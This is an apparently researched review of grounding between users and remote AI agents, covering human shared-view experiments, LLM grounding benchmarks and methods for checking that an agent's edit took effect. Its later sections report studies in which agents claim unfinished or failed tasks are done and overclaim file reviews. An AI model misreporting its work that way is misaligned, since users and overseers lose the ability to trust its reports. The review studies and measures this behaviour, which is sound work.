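Weaker evidence requires stronger assumptions. If Ann has only mentioned a candle to Bob, she must also assume that he understood her and remembers it. Clark and Marshall call this kind of evidence linguistic copresence. Mentioning a candle can also make its wick common ground, since people know that candles have wicks. Two people can rely on belonging to the same community for facts they have never encountered together, such as who the first American president was.

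A remote agent cannot reason this way. Its screenshot is good evidence that its own copy contains the chart, but does not show the user. Neither party can tell from the screenshot what the other has seen, so it fails the second condition. The agent also has no basis for assuming, as Ann does, that the other party is looking at the same time and paying attention.

The user and the agent still have linguistic copresence. When the user answers "I don't see it yet," the word "it" clearly refers to the chart, although she has never seen it. If the agent then writes "As the chart shows, sales rose in May," it is wrongly treating a chart that both can refer to as one that both can see.

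Looking at the same picture is not always enough to establish common ground either. *Dissecting Common Ground* applies Clark and Marshall's model to an operation in a teaching hospital, where the people present had to repair a reference to something in the endoscope's image. Part of the difficulty was learning to recognise the relevant structures.

### Whether people use what they know about a partner's view

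On Clark and Marshall's account, a listener who hears "the candle" should look for it among the things both people can see. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Taking Perspective in Conversation* by tracking listeners' eye movements. The listener and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a set of shelves with 16 slots. The director, who worked for the researchers and followed a script, told the listener which objects to move. Some slots were covered at the back, so only the listener could see what was in them.

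In one round the listener could see three candles, but the smallest was in a covered slot that the director couldn't see into. The director said, "Now put the small candle above it." He could only mean the smaller of the other two. In the control rounds, the covered slot contained something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey.

The 20 listeners had swapped roles with the director during practice, so they had seen the shelves from his side. They still looked at the covered slot about one and a half times as often when it held a candle as when it held the monkey. They also took a mean of 1.4 seconds longer (median 0.7) to settle on the right object. In 23% of the test rounds they reached for the hidden object, and in most of these they moved it. This never happened in the control rounds.

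To make sure listeners understood what was hidden, Keysar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 people, who put the objects into the covered slots themselves. These listeners reached for or grabbed the hidden object in 20% of the test rounds. The researchers concluded that people sometimes begin with their own point of view and use their knowledge of the other person's view to correct mistakes.

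Critics pointed out that the design made mistakes more likely, since the hidden candle fitted the words "small candle" better than the right one did. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) therefore used hidden objects identical to the shared ones. These still caused some interference, but listeners were more likely to look at the shared object from the start. In a second experiment, the speaker was sometimes misinformed about the display, and listeners quickly allowed for this. Other eye-tracking work found that, from the earliest stages of comprehension, children of five and six also took account of what their partner could see.

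*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* attributes much of listeners' apparent failure to consider the director's view to the scripted instructions. When a director says "the tape" to mean a cassette, and the listener can also see a roll of tape hidden from the director, the instruction is less informative than one would expect from a cooperative speaker. The paper compares scripted directors with unscripted ones and argues that the listeners' apparent failures came from reasonable expectations about how people talk.

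According to Heller and Brown-Schmidt, linguists and psychologists have widely adopted common ground as the basis of communication, but some psychologists still reject it. There is less disagreement about how people behave. They can use what they know about a partner's view, often very quickly, but an object that only they can see may still distract them.

The 20% figure does not estimate the error rate in ordinary work, because the researchers chose instructions that invited the error. But a user can easily be in the listener's position. If she has another chart open in a private draft and the agent mentions "the small chart", she may think of the wrong one even though she knows the agent can't see her draft. A more specific description would prevent the confusion.

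### Language models as partners

Researchers have adapted tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know and believe, to examine whether language models can keep track of who has seen what. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises two such studies from 2024, which found that models could have trouble understanding a situation, especially in conversation. Those results are two years old and are weak evidence about current models.

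Better reasoning would solve only part of the problem. By Halpern and Moses's definition, a party knows only what follows from the information it has received. A more capable model can draw more conclusions from that information, but if its messages and screenshots fit several explanations for the missing chart, it still has to ask the user or get a view of her screen.

Researchers also disagree about whether "common ground" is the right term when one party is a machine. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, reserves the term for people, because they can be mutually aware that they share knowledge. For a person and a computer, she prefers "shared context", which avoids treating the computer as human and reflects how unequal the partners are.

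Brennan thinks the theory of grounding applies to computers. In one of her examples, a user named Don wants to copy two files, a report and a budget, into a directory named "public". He types a command for each, and the system responds both times with only a prompt. But Don has forgotten to create the directory, so the system has copied his report into a file called "public" and then overwritten it with his budget. It gave no error message because both commands were legal. Brennan suggests that the system could have named the target file in its response, so that Don could compare what it had done with what he wanted.

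She also observes that when people work directly with icons and windows, the contents of the screen are a good estimate of the context they share with the computer. This is no longer true when an agent works on its own remote display, because the user and the agent then have separate screens.

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) apply the term "common ground" to agents. By this they mean operational alignment between the two parties, including their estimates of the current state of the world and of what is likely to happen next. They add that this does not imply that agents understand things as people do. They attribute this usage to Brennan, although in a footnote she explicitly reserves the term for human beings. The difference is mostly in vocabulary, since Bansal and colleagues share her concern that users need ways to verify what a system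 has done.

Poelitz and colleagues question whether mutual knowledge and beliefs are a sensible aim for people and language models at all. Language models do perform grounding acts, such as using the same description of an object as their partner, but a model could do this simply by repeating words, without any shared plan or goal. Poelitz and colleagues propose looking instead at whether the partners succeed in coordinating their actions, and they built a joint puzzle to measure this.

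An agent's wording is not a reliable sign that it has taken into account what the user can see. An agent might reply, "I understand that you can't see the chart," and then direct the user to the blue bars on page 14. The acknowledgement would be a grounding act, but it would not affect what the agent did next. An agent that asked which file the user had open would do more to establish common ground in the operational sense, even if it never said that it understood.

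## Experiments with and without a shared view

If the agent could see the user's screen, it would know at once whether the chart was on it. Researchers have measured how much such a view helps by giving two people a joint task and varying what one of them can see of the other's work. In most of these experiments, a "helper" who knows what the result should be gives instructions to a "worker" who handles the objects. The user who wants a chart in her report corresponds to the helper, and the agent that edits the file corresponds to the worker. The roles switch when an agent guides a user through steps.

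### Bicycle repairs with a head-mounted camera

In *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks*, Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003) had students repair a bicycle. In the first of two experiments, 60 students attempted three repairs, some alone and some with advice from an expert over an audio link. The advice cut the mean time per repair from 16.5 to 7.5 minutes and raised the quality score from 51% to 79%. For some pairs, a small camera on the student's head also showed the expert roughly what the student was looking at, but this made the repairs neither faster nor better.

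A shared view changed the conversation. Workers whose helper could not see them said more about which tool they were holding or which step they had just finished. Helpers who could see the worker gave more advice without being asked.

Helpers with video also responded differently when a worker described the state of the repair. They followed up with advice 56% of the time, compared with 42% for helpers without video. Over an audio link, a worker has to describe the repair just to keep the helper informed. A helper with video can already see how the repair is going, so the same description is more likely to mean that the worker is stuck. Similarly, an agent that could see the user's screen would already know that the page had no chart, so it could take "I don't see it yet" as a request to find out why.

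The second experiment added a condition in which the two people worked side by side. Each of the 25 workers did one repair per condition.

| Condition | Mean time per repair | Mean number of utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 9 minutes | 80 |
| Audio and head-mounted camera | 13 minutes | 138 |
| Audio only | 13 minutes | 123 |

The camera again saved no time. Kraut and colleagues think this was partly because its view was narrow. The camera moved with the worker's head, so parts of the bicycle and the work table were often out of view. Helpers also had no way to point at anything. "If I could point to it, it's right there," one complained.

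Pairs with the camera spent some of their time finding out what they could both see. When one worker said "Look at this," the helper had to ask, "Look at what?" Pairs often asked questions such as "Can you see the table?" with the camera, but almost never in the other two conditions. Two people standing next to a bicycle both know that they can see it, and over an audio link both know that the helper can't. With the camera, what the helper could see depended on where the worker's head was pointing.

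A user who sends an agent a screenshot creates a similar uncertainty. She may then scroll down and write "the paragraph below this", although the agent has only the screenshot. Kraut and colleagues recommend that future systems make it clear to everyone what is in the shared view.

### Who does the confirming

The camera had technical problems, including slipping on the worker's head, so the bicycle task was not an ideal test. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, used a computer task instead, in which software controlled exactly what the helper saw. The worker had to arrange four of eight coloured blocks on the screen to match a target pattern that only the helper could see, and the two talked aloud. Twelve pairs each solved 24 puzzles. Depending on the puzzle, the helper saw the worker's area immediately, after a three-second delay or not at all.

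| Helper's view of the work | Mean time per puzzle | Words per person |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 52 seconds | about 20 |
| Three seconds late | 70 seconds | about 30 |
| None | 77 seconds | about 45 |

The word counts are approximate because the table converts them back from logarithms, which Gergle and colleagues reported after adjusting for the time each puzzle took. The difference in time between a late view and no view was small enough to be due to chance.

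For some pairs, the blocks slowly changed colour, with a major change about every five seconds. A block that the helper called "the red one" could be orange by the time the worker reached for it. An immediate view saved these pairs far more time than it saved pairs whose blocks kept their colours. Making the puzzles harder to describe by overlapping the blocks did not clearly change how much the view helped. The view seems to have helped most when a description could go out of date while the partner was acting on it.

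Most of the extra words came from the workers, although their own screens were the same in every condition. When the helper could see the blocks, a worker could move one and wait for "All right, that's good." Otherwise, the worker had to describe the result, for example by saying "you see half of the red block". Relative to how much they said, pairs confirmed moves about equally often in both conditions, but without a shared view the worker did most of the confirming.

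In Keysar's experiments with the candles, listeners sometimes reached for an object that their partner could not see. These workers adapted to their partner's view much better, perhaps because the researchers told them in advance what the helper would see. They also had more than a split second to respond. An agent is rarely told what its user can see on the screen. If it were, it could take over the confirming, as the workers did, and describe the parts of the result that the user could not see.

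### Late, rotated and narrow views

A shared view might help the conversation, because the helper can say "the one on the left" and then see from the worker's next move whether she understood. It might also help by showing the helper which pieces are in place and therefore when to give the next instruction. Psychologists call this knowledge of the task's state situation awareness. One look at the screen usually provides both benefits, which makes them hard to tell apart.

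Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) tried to separate them in three further experiments with the puzzle, reported in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*. The table shows the mean times.

| Experiment | Pairs | What the helper saw | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 12 | The work area, immediately | 51 seconds |
| | | The work area, three seconds late | 69 seconds |
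| | | Nothing | 75 seconds |
| Rotation | 32 | The work area, the same way round as the worker | 37 seconds |
| | | The work area, mirrored and rotated | 86 seconds |
| Narrowing | 24 | The whole work area | 55 seconds |
| | | An area the size of four pieces | 59 seconds |
| | | An area the size of one piece | 68 seconds |
| | | Nothing | 92 seconds |

The delay experiment repeated the 2004 result with new pieces, either in plain colours or in hard-to-describe tartan patterns. Tartan puzzles took much longer than plain ones without a shared view, but the difference nearly disappeared when the view was immediate. Gergle and colleagues chose a delay of three seconds because their earlier study had found that communication broke down once the delay exceeded 950 milliseconds. That limit applies to people who are talking while one of them moves pieces, so a one-second delay will not bother a user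 who reads the agent's message an hour later.

In the rotation experiment, the software mirrored and rotated the helper's picture of the work area and the target in the same way. The helper could still compare the two to see whether a piece was in the right place, but the worker's "left" might now be the helper's "up". Pairs took more than twice as long. Some helpers gave up on directions. One had the worker slide a piece around and said "keep going" seven times until it reached the right spot.

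In half of these puzzles, the helper had no live picture, only snapshots that the worker sent by pressing a button. This raised the mean time from 50 to 73 seconds. The increase was much greater when the picture was also rotated. Workers tried to make up for the rotation by sending more snapshots, about 12 per puzzle instead of 5.

In the narrowing experiment, the helper saw the work through a smaller frame. Even a frame the size of one piece saved 25 seconds compared with no view, probably because the helper could see which piece the worker had picked up. A wider frame saved more time. Helpers with a small frame found it harder to keep track of the whole puzzle, and one asked the worker, "can you pan across please?"

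The main evidence for two separate benefits comes from what the pairs said. Coders who did not know the purpose of the study counted phrases in the recordings that described positions, such as "to the left of", and phrases that reported progress, such as "OK, it's there" or "ready for the next one?"

| Change to the helper's picture | Phrases about position | Phrases about progress |
|---|---|---|
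| Rotated | Fewer | No clear change |
| Narrowed | No clear change | More |

Rotation seems to have made it harder to talk about the pieces but not to follow the task, and narrowing did the reverse. If a shared view helped in only one way, the two changes should have affected the conversation similarly.

The argument is reasonable, but the separation is less clear than it looks in the table. Both effects on phrases were barely statistically significant, and a small sample can easily miss a change. Gergle and colleagues also concede that the smallest frame probably made it harder to agree on names for locations, which is part of the conversation rather than of tracking the task. The experiments are good evidence that both benefits exist, but they can't show how much each contributes.

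Both can go wrong for the chart as well. If the user reads the report on a phone, where the text flows differently, the agent's "top right of page 14" may not help her find the chart. The agent could still check whether the chart was there by looking at her screen. If she instead sends a close-up of the chart, she and the agent can easily discuss "the blue bars", but the picture won't show the agent that the new chart has pushed a table onto the next page.

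### GPT-4.1 as helper and worker

Poelitz and colleagues adapted the puzzle for a person and a language model. They recruited 40 people online and paired each with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Twenty people were helpers and 20 were workers, and half of each group had a shared view.

The worker had to find four pieces among 24, many of them similar, and put them in the right places. The helper could see the target but not the whole set of pieces. After a practice puzzle, each pair worked on four more that used the same pieces in new arrangements, so they could reuse any names they had agreed on for the pieces. The partners typed their messages and had up to five minutes per puzzle.

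The shared view consisted only of snapshots of the work area, which the helper received whenever the worker sent a message reporting a move. This resembles the 2013 setup in which human pairs had to send each other snapshots, which slowed them down compared with a live picture.

Pairs with the shared view nevertheless matched the target significantly more often than pairs without it. The success rate did not change significantly over the four puzzles in either condition, even though the pieces were the same each time.

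In the earlier studies, people without a shared view talked more to make up for it. Here, the total number of words hardly depended on the view. Requests for clarification were rarer without it, and so were repairs, the turns in which partners fix a misunderstanding. This was true of both the human helpers' messages and the model's messages when it was the worker.

Some of the human helpers tried to prevent misunderstandings from the start by giving coordinates and referring to pieces by numbers such as "ID16". The numbers came from the code that GPT-4.1 used to move the pieces, and people learned them only because they appeared in the model's replies. To use them later, people had to remember which number belonged to which pattern or ask the model for a list.

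GPT-4.1 adapted less to its partners' language than people did. After a few turns, a person usually shortened a description to "the checkerboard", while the model kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". This gave people more to read than they needed. An agent that identifies a chart by its internal object number in the file would be even less helpful, since the user may have no way to look the number up.

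Word counts alone are a poor guide to how well a pair is doing, because messages can become shorter when partners understand each other better or when they stop checking that they do. With a shared view, human helpers used fewer words from one puzzle to the next, as people do when they settle on short names. Without one, the model's instructions also became shorter when it was the helper, but Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of grounding, as the model did little to clear up ambiguity.

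### "Is that right?"

In one exchange without a shared view, GPT-4.1, as the helper, told a human worker to put a beige piece in the top right corner, next to a pink spiral. The worker asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied, "I can't see your current progress", and then described where to put another piece without checking the first.

The first part of the answer was true and useful to the person. But the model could see the target and could have asked which piece was now in the top right corner. Together they had all the information needed to answer the question, which is what Halpern and Moses call distributed knowledge. Moving on to the next piece may even have made things worse, because in ordinary conversation people who ask whether a step is right and are then given the next one tend to take that as a yes.

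A shared view did not always solve the problem either. In another pair, a human helper told GPT-4.1 to add a cream piece with horizontal lines and then to rotate it 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the model placed the same piece without rotating it, and the helper had to repeat the correction. The model could not have been sure that the new puzzle needed the same rotation, but it could have asked.

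People asked fewer questions as the puzzles went on. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people gave up because the model did not build on their questions. People may also make less effort with a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016) in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI.

Pairs without snapshots may also have made fewer repairs because they noticed fewer mistakes. The snapshots made mistakes visible, and without them a helper might have made no corrections because everything seemed to be going well. A low number of repairs can therefore mean that a pair made few mistakes, overlooked them or did not bother to fix them. In this study, the lower success rate without a view rules out the possibility that pairs made few mistakes.

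The human pairs of Gergle and colleagues solved nearly all their puzzles even without a shared view, but they took longer. The pairs with GPT-4.1 more often ended up with the wrong pattern. These results do not establish that only human pairs make up for a missing view, because Poelitz and colleagues tested no pairs of two people. The comparison rests on older studies in which the partners spoke aloud, chose from eight pieces instead of 24 and worked under different instructions.

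The study has other limits. Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and another language model, GPT-5.2, sorted the messages into clarifications, repairs and other types. Most importantly, the study tested only one model, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. Poelitz and colleagues say that other models, prompts or interfaces may produce different patterns. The benefit of the shared view is likely to hold for newer models because it agrees with two decades of research on people. The study's finding that the model rarely checks or clarifies is more likely to be out of date.

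GPT-4.1 was not unusual among models of its time in asking so little. Poelitz and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found language models asked for clarification less often than people do: *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* by Shaikh, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) and *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025). The 2024 paper in particular is best read as history, since the models of that year are long out of date.

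### Two models in one room

*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, March 2026) tested newer models without a human partner. It gave two copies of the same model different pictures of one computer-generated room. One copy, the "answerer", received a question that it could not reliably answer from its own picture, such as how many shelves the room contained. The two copies could exchange messages for up to ten rounds before the answerer gave its answer. The full test has 1,250 questions about 899 rooms.

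The best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning switched on, answered 72% of the questions correctly. It also scored 72% on a subset of 250 questions, on which pairs of university students who saw the same pictures and typed their messages scored 95%.

The gap depended heavily on the type of question. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% when the task was to name an object that appeared in both pictures, but 46% when the answerer had to work out the direction of an object outside its own picture. When the two copies had to judge whether a map of the room was correct, even the best models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people scored 94%.

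A low score might only mean that the models are bad at reasoning about rooms. Sikarwar and colleagues therefore gave some models both pictures at once, so no conversation was needed.

| Model | One copy with both pictures | Two copies with one picture each |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 78% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 53% |

Each model scored 10 to 12 percentage points lower when the pictures were split between two copies than when one copy had both. This drop is a fairly direct measure of what the models lose by having to put their views into words. Much of the difficulty lies elsewhere, since even a single copy with both pictures made many mistakes. More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash match objects and compare distances, but not work out directions or judge maps.

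The students also used fewer words, about 200 per conversation, while the models averaged more than twice as many. In one example, two people quickly established that both could see a sofa and a peach-coloured window, and described everything else in relation to these. Two copies of a model in the same room kept listing new things, such as a white couch, two desks and a television, without settling on a shared point of reference.

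Sikarwar and colleagues examined 150 conversations in which Gemini 3 Pro had failed. Only about 20% of the errors were failures to see an object or its features correctly. The largest group, 46%, were failures to connect the two views. Sometimes both copies treated two different objects as the same one, or counted a single object twice because each took the other's description to be of something else.

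These mistakes have close equivalents in office software. If the agent puts the chart into a copy of the report and both it and the user keep referring to "the report", they are treating two files as one. If they use different names for the same file, they may think they are discussing two files. The errors about directions and maps are less relevant, because working on documents rarely requires anyone to imagine a room from the other side.

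When a conversation went wrong, the students also recovered far more often, 79% of the time compared with 28% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Another model judged which conversations had gone wrong and whether the partners had recovered, so these figures are less certain than the test scores. Google has since released stronger models. Still, Gemini 3 Pro was far more capable than GPT-4.1 and had a similar weakness. It could describe its own view in detail but often failed to notice when its partner's description did not fit.

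## How an agent checks that its action took effect

Before an agent can help a user find a chart, it has to know whether the chart exists. Its own message, "I've added the chart to the report," is weak evidence that it does, because agents write such messages after checking very different things, or without checking anything.

### Four meanings of "done"

An agent that reports an edit as done may know only that it sent the command. It needs separate checks to confirm that the program accepted the command, that the stored document changed, and that the change appears where the user will look.

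| Claim | Check for the chart | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | The log of the agent's actions contains the insert command | The program may have ignored it |
| Accepted | The program's reply reports no error | The reply may confirm only that the command arrived |
| Stored | The agent reopens the saved report and finds the chart on page 14 | It may be the wrong report, or the chart may not display |
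| Visible | The agent opens the user's version in the user's program and looks at page 14 | Her copy may be out of date, or her window may be on another page |

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports from real programming sessions with the session logs. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the code without using it. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong repository, so the proposal the user was watching did not change. A third edited a list on a settings page but reported that an error message would now appear on the card the user had asked about, which was in a different part of the interface.

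A program can also accept a command and store the wrong thing. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar service and renamed its participant field from "attendees" to "guests" without notice. Agents that had scheduled a meeting before the change often kept writing "attendees", even when the tool's current definition listed "guests". The service returned "accepted", ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting without participants. An agent could have caught the error with one call to read the stored meeting. Across several such changes, agents with outdated experience succeeded on 26 to 49% of tasks when the documentation was complete, while agents new to the service succeeded on 88 to 100%.

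### A verification loop for the chart

An agent can check an edit in six steps:

1. Write down the expected change. For the chart, this could be "page 14 has one more chart than before, it shows sales by month, and nothing else has changed". The agent also counts the charts already on the page, so that it can't mistake an old one for the new one.
2. Act once.
3. Wait until the program is ready. The agent looks for a sign that the program has finished, such as a "Saved" notice, and sets a time limit.
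4. Make a fresh observation by reopening the saved file, taking a new screenshot or both.
5. Compare the observation with the expected change.
6. Reach a verdict.

If $e$ is the expected change and $o'$ the fresh observation, the verdict is

$$
\text{verdict} =
\begin{cases}
\text{confirmed} & \text{if } o' \text{ shows } e \\
\text{failed} & \text{if the program has finished and } o' \text{ rules out } e \\
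\text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Suppose that the application needs four seconds to save the chart, but its tool replies "success" immediately.

| Time | What the agent does or sees | Verdict on the stored report |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:09 | It reads the report and finds no charts on page 14 | None yet |
| 10:02:10 | It sends the insert command and the tool replies "success" | Unknown |
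| 10:02:11 | It reads the saved file and finds no chart. The program displays "Saving…" | Unknown |
| 10:02:14 | The program displays "Saved" | Unknown |
| 10:02:15 | It reads the file again and finds one chart of sales by month, with nothing else changed | Confirmed |

An agent that relied on the reply would have reported the chart at 10:02:10, four seconds too early, and would have been wrong if the save had then failed. An agent that treated the missing chart at 10:02:11 as a failure might have inserted a second one. If the program still displays "Saving…" when the time runs out, the verdict stays "unknown", and the agent should find out what happened to the first chart before trying again.

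An agent needs to check that its action had the intended effect and that everything that should stay the same did, because it can complete a task and still damage something else. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) score browser agents on both. In one of their tasks, the agent has to mark five invoice emails as read, and it fails if it also marks a sixth message.

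Yin and colleagues also tested agents in 504 runs where the test website returned a success response but left its data unchanged. Agents failed 70% of these runs. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an order, received the false response and finished without opening the order to check its status.

A new observation helps only if the agent compares it with what it expected. *RUIBench* (2026) found that agents controlling robots claimed completion in 82% of failed episodes with Claude Code and 71% with Codex. A fresh model, given only the final camera images that the agents had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Robots differ from office software, but the result suggests giving the comparison to a model that did not do the work.

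Checking the result after each change solved the problem in Xu and colleagues' tests, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model. The extra calls are easiest to justify where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Reading a change from screenshots

Many agents check their actions by comparing screenshots. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) measured how well models can tell what changed between screenshots. People carried out office tasks on Linux desktops while software recorded the screen and every click and keystroke. The researchers turned the recordings into 2,013 questions and tested eight models on them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

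In 1,550 of the questions, the model saw the screen just before and just after an action and had to identify the action. All eight models recognised clicks well. The best model reproduced typed text exactly in 84% of cases, but no model identified the exact key command in more than 46%. Key commands can change very little on the screen. Saving a file, for example, may change only one character in the title bar, so an agent that looks only at the screen may be unable to tell whether a report has been saved.

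The other 463 questions each had three screenshots, taken seconds or minutes apart, which the model had to put in order. In 105 of them, one screenshot came from a different recording, much as an agent's observations might include an old version of a report. The model had to pick it out and order the other two. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, with about 65% correct on both kinds of question, compared with 8% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8 picked out the unrelated screenshot in up to 97% of cases, but ordered the other two correctly only about half the time, barely better than chance.

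If only one of two screenshots shows a chart, the agent needs to know which screenshot came first to tell whether it added the chart or somebody removed it. Software can record the time of each screenshot, so the model does not have to judge the order.

In ordinary verification, an agent knows which action it took and only has to judge whether it worked, so the benchmark is harder in that respect. Human reviewers removed 1,182 of the original 2,732 before-and-after pairs, mainly because the images did not clearly point to a single action. This makes the benchmark easier than real use, where an agent has to deal with such images. Pillai and colleagues tested models available in July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

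### StateAct and its finish gate

An agent can instead read the stored data directly. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that does this for most of its work. Its main agent uses code to read and change the files, databases and page structures that hold the user's data. A screenshot of a spreadsheet may show the total 1,240, but the agent has to read the file to tell whether the cell contains a number or a formula. When code cannot reach something, a separate subagent uses the screen and mouse, which happened in 28 of 108 test tasks.

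When the main agent declares a task finished, an independent checker called the finish gate inspects the result. It receives the user's original instruction and can inspect the machine, but it does not see the main agent's plan, history or account of its work. The gate has to find the file or database named in the instruction and examine what is stored there. A copy that the agent made elsewhere does not count. If the gate finds a fault, the main agent has to correct it, for up to three rounds. In one calendar task, the gate rejected the result because the calendar had saved only eight of the 14 events, although a file in the Downloads folder contained all of them.

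The researchers tested StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks.

| System | Tasks fully solved | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screenshot-based agent | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct without the finish gate | 23.1% | 57.5% |
| StateAct with the main agent working through the screen | 18.5% | 51.3% |
| Code only, without subagents or the gate | 15.7% | 45.9% |

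StateAct also cost about $8 per task, compared with $72 for the standard agent. On an older benchmark with shorter tasks, it was only about one percentage point better.

The gate improved the results, but its approval was a poor sign that a task was fully correct. It eventually approved 96 of the 105 tasks that reached it, and 28 of those 96 (29%) were fully correct, almost the same as the 28% rate among all 105. It approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results. Only 14 of those 68 contained faults in saving or location that it could have been expected to catch. Most of the others had wrong values or rested on a misread instruction, and a checker that reads the same sources in the same way will usually repeat such errors. These figures understate the gate's usefulness because they count final verdicts, after the main agent had already fixed some of what the gate rejected.

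In the chart example, a finish gate could detect that the agent forgot to save the report. But if the agent misunderstood which sales figures the user wanted, the gate might well make the same mistake.

### A correct file and an empty page

Reading the file avoids the mistakes that models make with screenshots, but it does not check the display. StateAct's developers acknowledge that reading program state gives no advantage for visual goals, such as a chart's appearance. A file can contain a chart that the user's program displays as white space. *OSReward* (2026) describes a similar case in LibreCAD, a drawing program. An agent ran into repeated errors while inserting images but then saved the document successfully, which hid the errors and made the faulty drawing look finished.

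A screenshot can show a perfect chart in a report that the agent has not saved, so an agent that needs to be sure should read the saved file and then reopen the report to look at the page. This establishes what someone opening that version in the same program would see, but not what the user has open.

Such checks could catch at most four of the nine explanations for the missing chart. Rereading the edited file, like taking a fresh screenshot, would reveal only the restored version and the missed click. A checker that located the report from the user's instruction might also detect that the agent had edited a duplicate, and it could catch a chart by region if the user had asked for months. The other five explanations, such as a delayed update or a window at page 1, depend on the user's side. In all five, an agent could find the right chart in the right file and the user could still answer,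 "I don't see it yet."

### How often agents report unfinished work as done

Studies of false completion reports use two percentages that are easy to confuse: the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, and the share of its success claims that are false. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on qwen3.7-plus on 361 desktop tasks. It failed 71 and claimed success in 64 of those, or 90%. But it claimed success 331 times in total, so only 19% of its claims were false. Users who read "done" need the second percentage. It falls as an agent fails less often, even if the agent gets no better at admitting failure.

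The agent had an explicit way to declare a task failed but never used it in about 9,100 calls. In one failed run, it noticed a problem, writing, "Wait, I've been going in circles," but later reported the task as done.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review collections of files and checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed simulated customer service, where an agent might tell a customer that it had issued a refund when the database had no record of one.

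| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | qwen3.7-plus; UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 19% and 55% of success claims were false |
| Yin and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini; Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | On websites with deliberate faults, 54 to 85% of the runs that agents declared finished had failed |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash; GLM-5.3-Flash; Inkling; MiniMax-M3; Muse-Glimmer-30B; Qwen3.8-Flash | After unannounced changes to a tool with complete documentation, agents reported 347 of 348 failures as done |
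| Smyth and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6 luna, terra and sol; Grok 4.6; Gemini 3.1 Pro; GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash; DeepSeek-V4-Flash; Qwen3.8-27B | 68% of reviews left files unopened, and 80% of those either claimed to be complete or did not mention the gap |
| Yang and colleagues | Coding agents in real developers' sessions | 37% of 435 reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim |
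| Advani | Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5; GPT-5.2; Gemini 3 Pro and 3 Flash; GLM-5; two Qwen models | 36% of failures ended in a false claim of success |

These percentages can't be averaged because they measure different things. Yin and colleagues designed their websites to be difficult, and people's first-attempt success rate also fell on them, though by only 10 percentage points. The 37% figure is the closest to everyday work, but it includes even a long report with only one wrong claim, and all the sessions came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs.

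The file review results are worrying because the test was lenient. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agent had seen one line unique to it, and every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

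False claims may be rarer when the user can see the result. In Advani's airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, 45% and 48% of failures ended in a false claim. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check, 3% did. But the telecom tasks were the only set of this kind, and they differed from the others in other ways too.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, the logs did not support nine reports, all of which claimed completion. The logs contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial success.

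Asking a second model whether the first one succeeded is not necessarily a good safeguard. Advani tried five models as judges, and the best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, which is a good reason to hide the agent's account from the checker, as StateAct does. These judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues got much better results when they had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a coding report with the log. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%.

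### Tracing a failure to its cause

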